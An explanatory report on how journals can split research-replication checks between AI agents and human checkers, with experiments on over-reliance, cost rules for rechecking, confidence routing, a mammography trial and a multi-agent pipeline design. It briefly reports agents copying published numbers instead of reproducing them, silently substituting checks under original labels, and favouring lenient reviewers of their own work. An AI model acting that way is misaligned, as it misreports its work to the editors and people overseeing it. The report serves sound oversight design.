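To avoid looking only where the AI points, people can do their own check before seeing its output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people over-relied on the AI less when they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. None of this work involved checking research, but the reasoning carries over. A checker who has already written down that the standard errors ignore clustering by town will still have that problem on record if the AI's list covers only other problems.

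People may not like working this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one tool that showed them an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code. The experiment did not measure how many errors they found.

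What the AI shows people matters too, and here the evidence is better. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had online workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence and gave its own verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of its output and looked closely at the 280 sentences on which it was least confident:

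| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes. Showing people one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" made no measurable difference.

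This seems to conflict with the 2026 meta-analysis, in which people gained more when the AI gave explanations. The two results are compatible if most of those AIs were usually right. If we assume that people who see a wrong verdict are correct only half the time, the figures in the table imply that showing the verdict beats showing only quotations when the AI is right in more than about two-thirds of cases. The AI was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences. The meta-analysis also can't show that explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments that included them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

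For the training study, an AI that follows this advice would show the checker the line of code that labels a town "untrained" next to the appendix line that lists it as a programme town. A message saying only "major error, high confidence" would give the checker a conclusion but no evidence to check it against.

Knowing where the AI tends to fail should also help. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that teams do better after training on the strengths and weaknesses of both partners. The hour of training before the 2024 experiment seems to have mainly covered how to use ChatGPT, including uploading files and analysing data. Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in today's AI reviewers. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and treating minor issues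 as serious. Nobody has yet tested whether people who know this list catch more of an AI's mistakes.

A general warning or a confidence score doesn't have the same effect. The workers in the fact-checking experiment read several warnings that the AI could mislead them. Those who saw its verdict and confidence score still relied on it too much, even though the scores matched its accuracy fairly well.

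None of these experiments varied how much time people had to check an AI's work, but several suggest that checking takes longer than one might hope. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues saved no time even when the review listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and confirm it in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many AI comments but took longer on average to close each change. A journal that gives its checkers an AI and cuts their hours may encourage them to accept whatever the AI reports.

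But more time doesn't guarantee a more careful check. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written. The reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex ones, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The researchers didn't count the faults the reviewers found, so the extra time may still have helped.

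### When the AI becomes the better checker

A person can make the result worse once the AI is clearly better at a decision. Suppose an AI and a person each rule on whether 100 reported errors are real. The AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

The person and the AI disagree on 23 errors, and the person is right about only four of them. If she always has the last word, the pair gets 80 right, fewer than the 95 the AI gets alone. If she gives way half the time at random, the pair gets about 87 or 88. To beat the AI, she has to overrule it on some of those four errors without overruling it on as many of the other 19. She needs specific knowledge of the case for that, not just a general impression. For example, she might know that the authors changed the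 list of towns after the appendix was printed.

Searching for errors is different, because a weaker checker can add errors to the list without removing any. If the AI finds 90 of 100 errors and a person independently finds 30, she will find about three of the ten the AI missed. Together they find about 93, so the pair passes the second standard. Whether the three extra errors justify her wages depends on how serious they are and how many false alarms she adds.

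An AI that is more accurate than people on average may be less accurate on cases that can be picked out in advance. The fact-checking AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, well ahead of the workers. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority vote of several workers was right on 71.3%.

People improve as well. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers later, their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations that had helped them before no longer made a significant difference, and the workers were now less accurate when they saw the AI's full output than when they worked without it. Some of the improvement may have come from a change in who took part, but the results suggest that help designed for beginners can hinder people with practice.

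### Will people keep the skill to oversee the AI?

If workers become better fact-checkers by checking facts, as the same result suggests, researchers who leave error checks to an agent may never become skilled enough to notice its mistakes. Those who already have the skill may gradually lose it.

None of the experiments above measured this. The 2024 teams worked for a single day, the developers reviewed at most three programs each, and the fact-checkers were gaining practice during the study. Vaccaro and colleagues state that the estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Brodeur and colleagues mention the erosion of expertise as a known concern about AI, but they didn't design their experiment to detect it.

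The risk is worth taking seriously because experienced checkers seem to notice more, judging by the Institute for Replication's study of 110 articles, and much of their experience presumably comes from the routine work that agents now do well. For example, someone who spends days cleaning survey data learns that a zero can mean "missing", which a checker of the 2024 paper on terrorism had to suspect. People have fewer chances to learn this if they only ever receive finished output from an agent.

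Losing some skills would not matter. Few people need to be good at repairing file paths if an agent does it reliably and a program can confirm that the script ran. It would be more worrying if people got worse at noticing that a plausible number is wrong, because they still have to do that when there is no published figure to compare it with. To measure this, researchers could have the same people look for known errors without AI, once before they start working with agents and again a year or two later. They would also need a comparison group that kept checking papers by hand, since people may get better or worse for other reasons.

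## Which steps should people do, and how much should they recheck?

Agents can lead on rerunning code and writing new analyses, while people should choose which robustness checks count and decide how serious a problem is. How much of an agent's work people should recheck depends on how often the agent errs, how likely people are to notice its errors, how much harm a missed error would do and how much effort the check takes. A simple rule can combine these four numbers, although for most papers the estimate of harm is little better than a guess.

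### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose an agent has rerun the economists' code for the training study, and an editor has to decide whether to pay someone to check the result. The rule uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent made an error.
- s is the chance that the person catches the error if there is one.
- L is the cost of a missed error.
- c is the cost of the check.

If nobody checks, the expected cost is p × L. If someone does, the editor pays c for certain, and an error still gets through with probability p × (1 − s). Checking is therefore cheaper when

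c + p × (1 − s) × L < p × L

which simplifies to p × s × L > c. Dividing by p × s gives the break-even point, the cost of a missed error above which the check pays.

For c, the editor could use $365, the estimated average cost of reproducing an economics study. For p, she could use 0.22, because in the test by Alizadeh and colleagues Claude Code got at least one task wrong on 22% of the papers. If s is 0.9, the break-even point is 365 / (0.22 × 0.9), or about $1,840. Here is how it moves when one input changes:

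| p | s | c | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.9 | $365 | $1,840 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | $365 | $8,110 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | $365 | $7,540 |
| 0.22 | 0.9 | $750 | $3,790 |

These inputs are illustrative, and no journal has measured all four for its own papers. The cost of checking is the easiest to measure, because checkers can record their hours. The agent's error rate is harder to measure. The 22% figure leaves out errors on papers with real problems, and a new model can make it out of date within months. The error rate also depends on the task. The best of the original systems tested on *REPRO-Bench* (2025) misjudged the reproducibility of 63% of papers.

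To measure s, someone has to give people work with known errors and count how many they catch. The 0.9 is a guess for errors in rerunning code, a task at which 94% of the human-only teams succeeded in 2024. It is far too high for errors in the code itself, since those teams found only about 22% of the known ones.

L is the hardest to measure. Suppose a government is considering a $2 million training programme, and there is a 5% chance that a missed error in the study would lead it to waste the money. L is then $100,000, and a $365 check with s = 0.9 is worth its cost whenever the agent's error rate is above 0.4%. For a paper nobody will ever use, L is close to zero and no check is worth its cost. Editors often can't tell at publication which papers will be used.

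The rule also leaves out the errors that checking can introduce. Suppose the person wrongly "corrects" 5% of the agent's right answers, and each wrong correction costs as much as a missed error. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.9, checking prevents errors in 4.5% of cases and introduces them in 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), so it would do more harm than good even if it were free. With p = 0.22, it prevents errors in 19.8% of cases and introduces them in 3.9%, so it is still worth paying for if an error costs more than about $2,300.

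### Matches and mismatches need different checks

An editor knows what the agent reported, so she can do better than apply the 22% to every paper. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 150 don't reproduce and the agent wrongly fails 187 of the other 850.

That example assumed that the agent reports every real failure. Suppose instead that it wrongly clears 37% of the papers that don't reproduce, the rate at which Claude Code gave figures for missing data when it could read the article:

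| Agent's report | Papers | Reports that are wrong | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't match | 282 | 187 (66%) | $610 |
| Matches | 718 | 55 (8%) | $5,300 |

(The last column uses c = $365 and s = 0.9.)

A mismatch is therefore worth checking for almost any paper that matters to someone. A match is worth a full check only when more is at stake, though a cheaper check may be worthwhile at lower stakes. Suppose a research assistant can open the output file and read the log for $40, and would notice 60% of the false matches. Her check is worth doing if a missed error would cost more than about $870.

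### Who should lead each step?

The table applies the same reasoning to the steps of a check. The suggestions in the last two columns are judgements, and no experiment has tested this division of work as a whole.

| Step | Evidence | Who leads | What the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Claude Code got every task right on 78% of papers that reproduce | Agent | A person reads the output and log after a match, and reruns the code after a mismatch |
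| Look for coding errors | In 2024, human-only teams found about 22% of known errors and AI-led teams about 7% | Both, separately | Each tries to confirm what the other found |
| Write new code | The best agent got the sign right for 91% of coefficients, but missed up to a fifth by a wide margin | Agent, starting from the authors' code if there is any | A person inspects the changed lines and new variables, above all when a check fails |
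| Propose robustness checks | Agents listed 1,857 options for ten papers, but two models agreed on the validity of only 66% of those compared | Agent lists, person chooses | The agent runs the chosen checks |
| Judge seriousness | A GPT-5 checker rated 24 of 86 serious mistakes as minor | Person | The agent fixes the problem, reruns the analysis and reports what changed |

People should check the early steps first, because an error there carries into everything that follows. The loss from an error in the first regression therefore includes the damage to every later conclusion that depends on it.

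For robustness checks, s depends on the kind of mistake. A specialist reading the agent's list may quickly notice an invalid option but is much less likely to notice that an important one is missing. She should therefore also think about the design without the list in front of her.

People can also use the rule to decide when to read the mistakes that an agent marks as minor. Human reviewers considered 13% of the GPT-5 checker's "minor" mistakes serious. If reading one such mistake costs $10 and the reader recognises 70% of the serious ones (a guess), reading them is worthwhile once an overlooked serious mistake costs more than about $110.

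### Dividing the work by case

The table divides work by step, so every paper goes through the same sequence of people and agents. An editor can also divide it by case, for example by sending papers with complete public data to an agent and those with restricted data to a person.

Deciding case by case whether a person or an AI should check a paper works best when the editor can see a feature that predicts failure. In the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex couldn't get a result for 38.9% of the tasks from papers that used Stata, compared with 9.6% for papers that used R. An editor who uses Codex could reasonably send the Stata papers to people. There is little support for doing the same with Claude Code, which got every task right on 75% of the R papers and 71.4% of the Stata papers. There were only seven Stata papers, so one more success would have put Stata ahead.

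When no visible feature predicts failure, a person or the AI has to judge each case. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested which of them should do so in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). The details here come from the working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019). Online workers and an image-recognition system classified the same 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each. Some workers knew the AI's overall accuracy and could hand it any photograph. In another arrangement, the AI classified the photographs for which its confidence was high and passed the rest to a person.

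| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People decide what to hand to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI decides what to hand to people | 87.0% |

People who could hand photographs to the AI did not score significantly higher than people who worked alone. They would have scored 77.0% if they had given the AI every photograph. When the AI chose who handled each photograph, the pair scored close to 89.9%, which is what they would have scored if each photograph had gone to whichever of the two knew the answer.

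People didn't seem to distrust the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers advised some workers to hand over to it every photograph they weren't certain about. The share they handed over rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When the researchers enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5%, still not significantly better than the AI alone. The workers followed the rule, but on the harder photographs their certainty had almost no relation to how difficult the photograph was. In a further experiment, telling people the right answer after each photograph made no measurable difference.

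The 87.0% comes partly from a simulation. The workers in that group classified all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI had passed on only those below its cut-off. In real use, people would receive a stream of difficult cases, which could make them more careful or tire them out. The workers were also not specialists, and an economist may know better which papers she can judge.

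Even so, the experiments are a reason not to let checkers pick the papers they feel best able to handle. An editor would do better to assign papers by a rule based on past results, if she has a signal that separates easy papers from hard ones.

### Can an agent's confidence decide who checks?

The AI in those experiments gave each photograph a score that worked as a probability. Its average score was 76.9%, and it got 77 of the 100 right. But a good average isn't enough for deciding which photographs to hand over to people. A system that reported 77% for every photograph would have about the same average, and nobody could use its scores to choose between photographs.

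An agent that checks papers can also say how confident it is, but a journal should test such statements before relying on them. Suppose an editor gives an agent 200 papers for which people already know the answers, and compares its stated confidence with its results:

| Stated confidence | Papers | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 (80%) | 24 |
| 70% | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 |

If the editor sends only the less confident group to people, those people check 40% of the papers and see 20 of the 44 errors (45%). A random 40% of the papers would include almost as many errors. The agent's confidence therefore barely helps the editor choose which papers people should check, although the agent is right somewhat more often when it reports higher confidence.

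Focus group participants in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* complained that the models were overconfident, though they had used models from 2024. An agent that treats a copied number as a successful reproduction may also be confident in that result, so the test papers should include some that can't be reproduced. The test papers should also resemble the journal's own submissions, because a score that works on tidy packages may fail on untidy ones.

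### A large trial in breast screening

The largest trial of case-by-case routing comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

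*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The table also shows the cancers found at screening and the workload, which come from an earlier analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

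| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% lower |

These are good results for a system that cut the reading by 44%. A cut of that size from two readings per woman implies that roughly 88% of the women had only one.

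ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report from The Lancet's press material, describes the change in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. But there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that the AI-supported method wasn't more than 20% worse, and it did. It didn't show that the method prevents interval cancers.

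The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the women. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured either breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

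The trial can't show how much the routing contributed, because the same AI also marked suspicious areas. Most women had fewer human readings than before, so the marks may well explain much of the increase in detection. According to ecancer, the researchers also acknowledge that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. Still, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

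A risk score also needs retesting whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography system on past screening examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more of these cancers would have gone to two readers after the update.

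For interval cancers, however, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so the newer version was no better at finding cancers that radiologists had missed or couldn't have seen. Many were probably invisible at the time, since only 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, according to estimates reported by ecancer.

Similarly, if a journal tests an agent's confidence only on errors people have already found, it may learn little about how reliable that confidence is on errors people tend to miss.

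### Why papers are harder to route than mammograms

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI's AI arm, so the trial compared one human reader with two. A journal that lets an agent clear papers alone removes the last human reader. MASAI didn't measure how many cancers would have been missed if nobody had read the low-risk mammograms.

Problems are also much more common in papers. Doctors found about eight cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm, counting interval cancers, while the Institute for Replication found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies it checked. Suppose a risk score flags 90% of the cases with a problem and 10% of the cases without one:

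| | Women | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a problem | 8 | 250 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 106 | 300 |
| Problems left in the low-risk group | About 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 28 |

With the same score, a "low-risk" paper is about 40 times as likely to have a problem as a "low-risk" mammogram. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because many coding errors do no harm. But an editor still can't assume that a score good enough for screening mammograms is good enough for clearing papers.

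The kind of task also matters. In the studies that Sánchez reviewed, AI helped doctors find specific things. In one trial, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI did not help in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

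Looking for a published coefficient in an output file is more like finding an adenoma, while judging whether an error undermines a claim is more like making a diagnosis. The analogy is loose because the diagnosis trial used written cases and an old model.

Questions about photographs and mammograms also have answers that everyone eventually accepts. People can agree on whether a photograph shows a poodle, and a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer. Researchers can test a risk score against thousands of such answers. There is no comparable record of which coding errors were serious, and if there were, specialists would disagree about some of the entries.

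### Rechecking papers that the agent has cleared

Within two years, doctors diagnosed many of the cancers that screening had missed, so MASAI could count them. Coding errors produce no symptoms that would reveal them later, so if an agent clears the training study and nobody looks at it again, the mislabelled towns can stay in the data for good. To find missed problems, a journal therefore has to recheck some of the papers that the agent has cleared.

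People should recheck a random sample of papers. If they choose the ones that look suspicious, they may find more problems, but they can't work out how common problems are in the rest. They would also tend to miss problems in papers that look sound.

Suppose a journal has people recheck n randomly chosen cleared papers, and they find nothing wrong. If 5% of all the cleared papers had a problem, and people never missed one, the chance of n clean rechecks would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. So after 59 clean rechecks, the journal can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the cleared papers have a problem.

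People do miss problems, though. If they catch only 22%, a paper chosen at random has a problem that they notice with probability 0.05 × 0.22, or 1.1%. The journal then needs

0.989ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log(0.05) / log(0.989) = 270.8

or 271 clean rechecks. The same formula gives the number for other targets:

| To show that the rate of missed problems is below | People catch all | People catch 90% | People catch 22% |
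|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 135 |
| 5% | 59 | 66 | 271 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 1,361 |

At $365 each, 59 rechecks cost about $21,500 and 271 cost about $99,000. The 22% figure suits rechecks meant to find coding errors. If the rechecks only test whether the agent's matches are real, 90% is a more reasonable guess. A careful search for coding errors would cost far more than $365 per paper but should catch more of them, so a journal might get a better answer by checking fewer papers thoroughly.

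If people find a problem, they shouldn't just correct that paper and report the rest as clean. If they find one problem in 59 rechecks, and the rechecks miss nothing, the journal can rule out only problem rates above about 8%. It would need 93 such rechecks, with only one problem found, to bring that limit back below 5%.

The result also applies only to the papers and the agent that the sample covered. When the journal switches to a new model or starts accepting a different kind of paper, it has to start counting again. Clean rechecks from before the change may suggest what to expect, but an update can change some results a lot and leave others as they were, as happened with the mammography software.

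The share of problems that people catch may change too. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study in which doctors' adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Other things may have changed over the same period, so this is weak evidence that AI eroded their skill. But if research checkers also came to catch a smaller share of problems, the journal would need more clean rechecks to support the same claim, and it couldn't detect the decline from the rechecks alone.

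### Screening thousands of papers or deciding about one

The best division of work depends on whether someone wants to find as many problems as possible for a given budget or to reach the right decision on a particular paper. The 1,000 papers from earlier in this section show the difference. People could check them all at $365 each. Or an agent could go first, with people rechecking its 282 mismatches and a random 59 of the 718 papers it cleared:

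| | People check everything | Agent goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that people check | 1,000 | 341 |
| Cost of people's work | $365,000 | About $124,000 |
| Papers with real problems found, out of 150 | 135 | About 90 |
| Cost per problem found | $2,700 | $1,390 |

(People catch 90% of the problems in the papers they check. The cost of running the agent isn't included.)

For a journal that wants to screen its back catalogue, the agent-first plan is clearly better value. It finds two-thirds as many problems for a third of the money, and the journal could spend the savings on screening another 2,000 papers. The random sample would almost certainly include some of the 55 papers the agent had wrongly cleared, about four or five on average, so the journal would learn that it can't treat a cleared paper as sound. Checking the remaining 659 papers would find about 45 more problems at $5,300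 each, the same as the rule's figure for checking a match.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* suggests that research assistants or undergraduates could do some of this work more cheaply than senior researchers. Using them makes sense for reading logs and confirming matches, but is riskier for finding coding errors, where experience seems to help. A lower c doesn't help if s falls by the same proportion.

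It hardly matters to an editor deciding whether to retract one paper, or to an official who wants to act on it, that the agent finds problems cheaply on average. If a wrong decision would cost $100,000, even an 8% chance that the agent's "match" is false is far too high to leave unchecked. In the training study, a good use of the extra money for checking would be to ask a specialist about clustering by town, since another correct rerun would only produce 0.050 again.

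An accusation against one paper can also do harm. On the same assumptions, two-thirds of the agent's mismatches are its own mistakes. In a screening project, such a mistake wastes $365 and some of a checker's time. If someone publishes it as a finding, the authors have to defend a study that had nothing wrong with it. A person should therefore confirm any mismatch before anyone publishes it alongside the authors' names.

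## How should the work be arranged so that mistakes are caught?

Each agent should have one job, see only what that job requires, and hand over files that another agent or a person can check. People should decide what to check at the start and what the results mean at the end, and they should let the paper's authors reply before publishing anything. Gao and Xiao used much of this arrangement on ten published papers, and the reviewing agents caught mistakes that would have produced plausible but wrong numbers. Nobody has yet compared this arrangement with a simpler one, so the case for each safeguard rests mainly on the failure it prevents.

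### One paper from intake to publication

Suppose a journal wants to check the training study. The arrangement below is based on Gao and Xiao's system, but it hides the published results from the agent that reruns the code and gives people more to do.

| Step | Who acts | What they may see | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Editor | Everything | The claim, the number to reproduce and the rule for a match |
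| Rerun the code | Rerunning agent | Data, code and a description of the methods, without results | Output files and a log |
| Compare | Script | The output and the published numbers | A list of matches and gaps |
| Look for errors | A person and an agent, separately | Paper, data and code, but not each other's list | Two lists, with the line of code for each error |
| Propose checks | Proposing agent and specialist, separately | Paper, data and code | Two lists of possible checks |
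| Choose checks | Rating agent advises, specialist decides | Both lists and the data, but no new estimates | A dated list of checks and one method for p-values |
| Run the checks | Running agent | The dated list, data and code | A script, and a row for every check, even one that wouldn't run |
| Review the work | Reviewing agent | Everything, including the logs | A list of errors by severity |
| Judge the results | Specialist | Everything | A written decision on what each result means for the claim |
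| Publish | Editor and the authors | The draft report, code and output | A signed report with the authors' reply |

The editor records the claim, a 5% rise in wages, and the number to reproduce, the 0.050 in the main table. If the paper is unpublished, she also gets the authors' consent for the journal to send it to an outside AI service. The agent that reruns the code gets 0.050, and the script records a match. A person and an agent each read the code, and one of them notices the two mislabelled towns.

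The proposing agent lists dozens of checks. The specialist, who wrote her own list before seeing the agent's, adds the comparison that counts workers instead of towns. She then approves five checks and specifies standard errors clustered by town.

When the running agent adds each worker's earlier wage, it turns 400 missing values into zeros. The reviewing agent recalculates this check from the data, gets a different coefficient and reports the error, which the running agent corrects. The specialist concludes that the published result isn't significant once the standard errors are clustered by town. The economists write a reply to the draft, and the editor publishes the two together.

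### Hide the published results from the agent that computes

An agent that has the published number can copy it, as Claude Code sometimes did when the data were missing, or adjust its code until it produces the same number. To prevent both, the journal has to give the rerunning agent a description of the methods instead of the paper, and delete any saved results, the title and the authors' names from the package.

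Gao and Xiao were less strict in the ten-paper study and gave their reproducing agent the published estimates as targets. As protection, they required the agent to hand over working code, and they had the separate program session that coordinated the agents compare the results with the targets.

In their study of 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao took more care to avoid steering the agents toward an expected result. If the first attempt did not match the published estimate, another agent looked for mistakes in the data and code, but it was not allowed to search for a different analysis that would come closer. No agent was allowed to read other researchers' critiques or replications of the paper, since it might have learned from them what to find.

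Hiding the paper has a drawback, because an agent may need it to understand a variable name. After the rerun, the journal can let a different agent with full access investigate any gaps. Kohler and colleagues did this when they compared re-implemented tables with the original code.

### Choose the checks before anyone sees an estimate

A checker who chooses what to report after seeing the results can make almost any paper look fragile. Suppose the training result is sound, and each of ten reasonable checks has a 10% chance of losing significance through noise alone. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

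1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If one of ten checks fails, a report that mentions only that failure would be misleading, even if every number in it was correct. Checks on the same data are usually related, so the chance that at least one fails by luck is lower than it would be for independent checks, but the problem remains. If the specialist has dated the list of checks in advance and the report covers all ten, readers will see that nine passed.

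The method for calculating p-values also needs to be fixed in advance. The verdict on Paper H in the ten-paper study depended on this method, so an agent could determine the verdict by choosing the method afterwards. Gao and Xiao's rating agent had to name the method in writing before any alternative estimate existed. A script then confirmed that the agent had done so, that every proposed option had a rating, and that the number of specifications was within the allowed range.

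An agent can also break the commitment silently. If a check is impossible, for example because a variable is missing, the running agent might substitute something similar and keep the original label. Gao and Xiao told their reviewing agent to treat this as the worst kind of failure. The running agent had to record the check as infeasible and explain why.

### Separate proposing, running and reviewing

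An agent that lists options and judges them at the same time may leave out those it would reject, so nobody else can challenge its judgment. Gao and Xiao told the proposing agent not to assess validity at all. The rating agent was told to judge the authors' own choices as severely as any others. The reviewing agent could report errors but not edit the code, and the agent running the code had to fix each important error or rebut it in writing with evidence.

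The reviewer should be separate because an agent shouldn't decide which criticisms of its own work count. In the two AI research projects by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the reviews of their own drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool and cited it in their final reports.

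Separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement, however. In the ten-paper study, the proposing, rating and reviewing agents all ran on Claude Opus 5, so they may miss the same mistakes. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the work, it reversed 17 of the 334 ratings that Gao and Xiao could compare, rating an option invalid that Opus had rated valid, or the reverse. A journal can make the review more independent at little cost by running it on another company's model.

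Scripts are good at checking the handovers between agents. For example, a script can confirm that all five approved checks have a row in the results, or that a figure of 0.042 in the report comes from the output file. Gao and Xiao's reporting agent could not type any number from memory and had to write a program that took each one from the results.

A script can correctly calculate a number that answers the wrong question. In GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment of Paper F, the agents tested only the paper's secondary analysis, then compared its estimates with the sign published for the main analysis. The report gave the share of estimates with the published sign as 29%, when the correct figure was 71%, even though the code had passed its review. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which presents a system of scripts for testing research claims, similarly warns that a passing verdict doesn't certify the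 claim. A person who knows what the paper argues should therefore check the headline numbers against the scope that the editor set at the start.

### What the reviewing agents caught

Across the ten papers, Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents recorded five "blockers", errors that made the results untrustworthy, and 41 major problems. The running agents fixed or rebutted all of them, and no paper needed more than one round of fixes. Most of the problems were ordinary programming ones, but a few concerned the statistics.

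In one case, an agent described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, the method that redraws the treatment assignment many times. In the training study, an agent would make this kind of mistake if it shuffled the label "trained" among individual workers even though the programme went to whole towns. The p-value would look normal but be far too small.

In another case, an agent's placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, seems to have picked up the real effect. Paper A studied a policy that began on a single date. The agents recalculated the effect at 172 false dates, but most of the periods around the nearest false dates included the real one. After the reviewer pointed this out, the agents moved the false dates further away. The p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.035 in one version of the test and from 0.12 to 0.006 in another.

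A correction made after the commitment turned an insignificant result into a significant one. The reason for it was good, and Gao and Xiao report the results from before and after. Reporting both seems the right rule for any late change, because readers can then judge whether the reason would have convinced them without the better p-value. Readers may well disagree in this case, because a third model, GPT-6 Astra, later rated the whole test invalid.

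The reviewing agents caught both statistical errors before people reviewed the same files. Gao and Xiao see this as a sign of an uneven division of labour, in which agents find the substantive errors first. The result shows that a reviewer with access to the code can catch mistakes that can't be seen in the final numbers. Someone who read only the finished report would have had little chance of noticing that a test with a plausible p-value was invalid.

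The tally doesn't show that agents review better than people. The agents looked first, so people never had the chance to find these errors themselves, and people reviewed mainly the set-up files and the final reports. The tally also leaves out errors that everyone missed, because nobody had planted known errors in the code. To compare the two, researchers would have to give people and agents the same uncorrected scripts, containing known errors, and count how many each group found.

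The finance study suggests that such errors are common. In the first round of code review, Gao and Xiao's auditing agents reported at least one serious problem in 186 of the 324 papers (57%), not counting the critical errors. An editor should therefore expect the first version of an agent's robustness checks to contain mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer, human or AI, who reads only the finished paper misses too much. In late 2026, the research platform alphaXiv published a report on 936 agents from 35 laboratories that had each led one study over 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers, where, according to Times Higher Education, running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviews of the text alone had missed.

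*Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese news article from Báo Mới, reports that when agents checked important review comments by running code and comparing the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. It isn't clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so the figure could mean that about half of the disputed findings were wrong or that about half of the serious criticisms were. Either way, an editor who relied on the text reviews would have made many bad decisions.

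The 156 cases all involved important criticisms, so they don't show how often the agents' papers were wrong in general. The report also hasn't been peer reviewed, and Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

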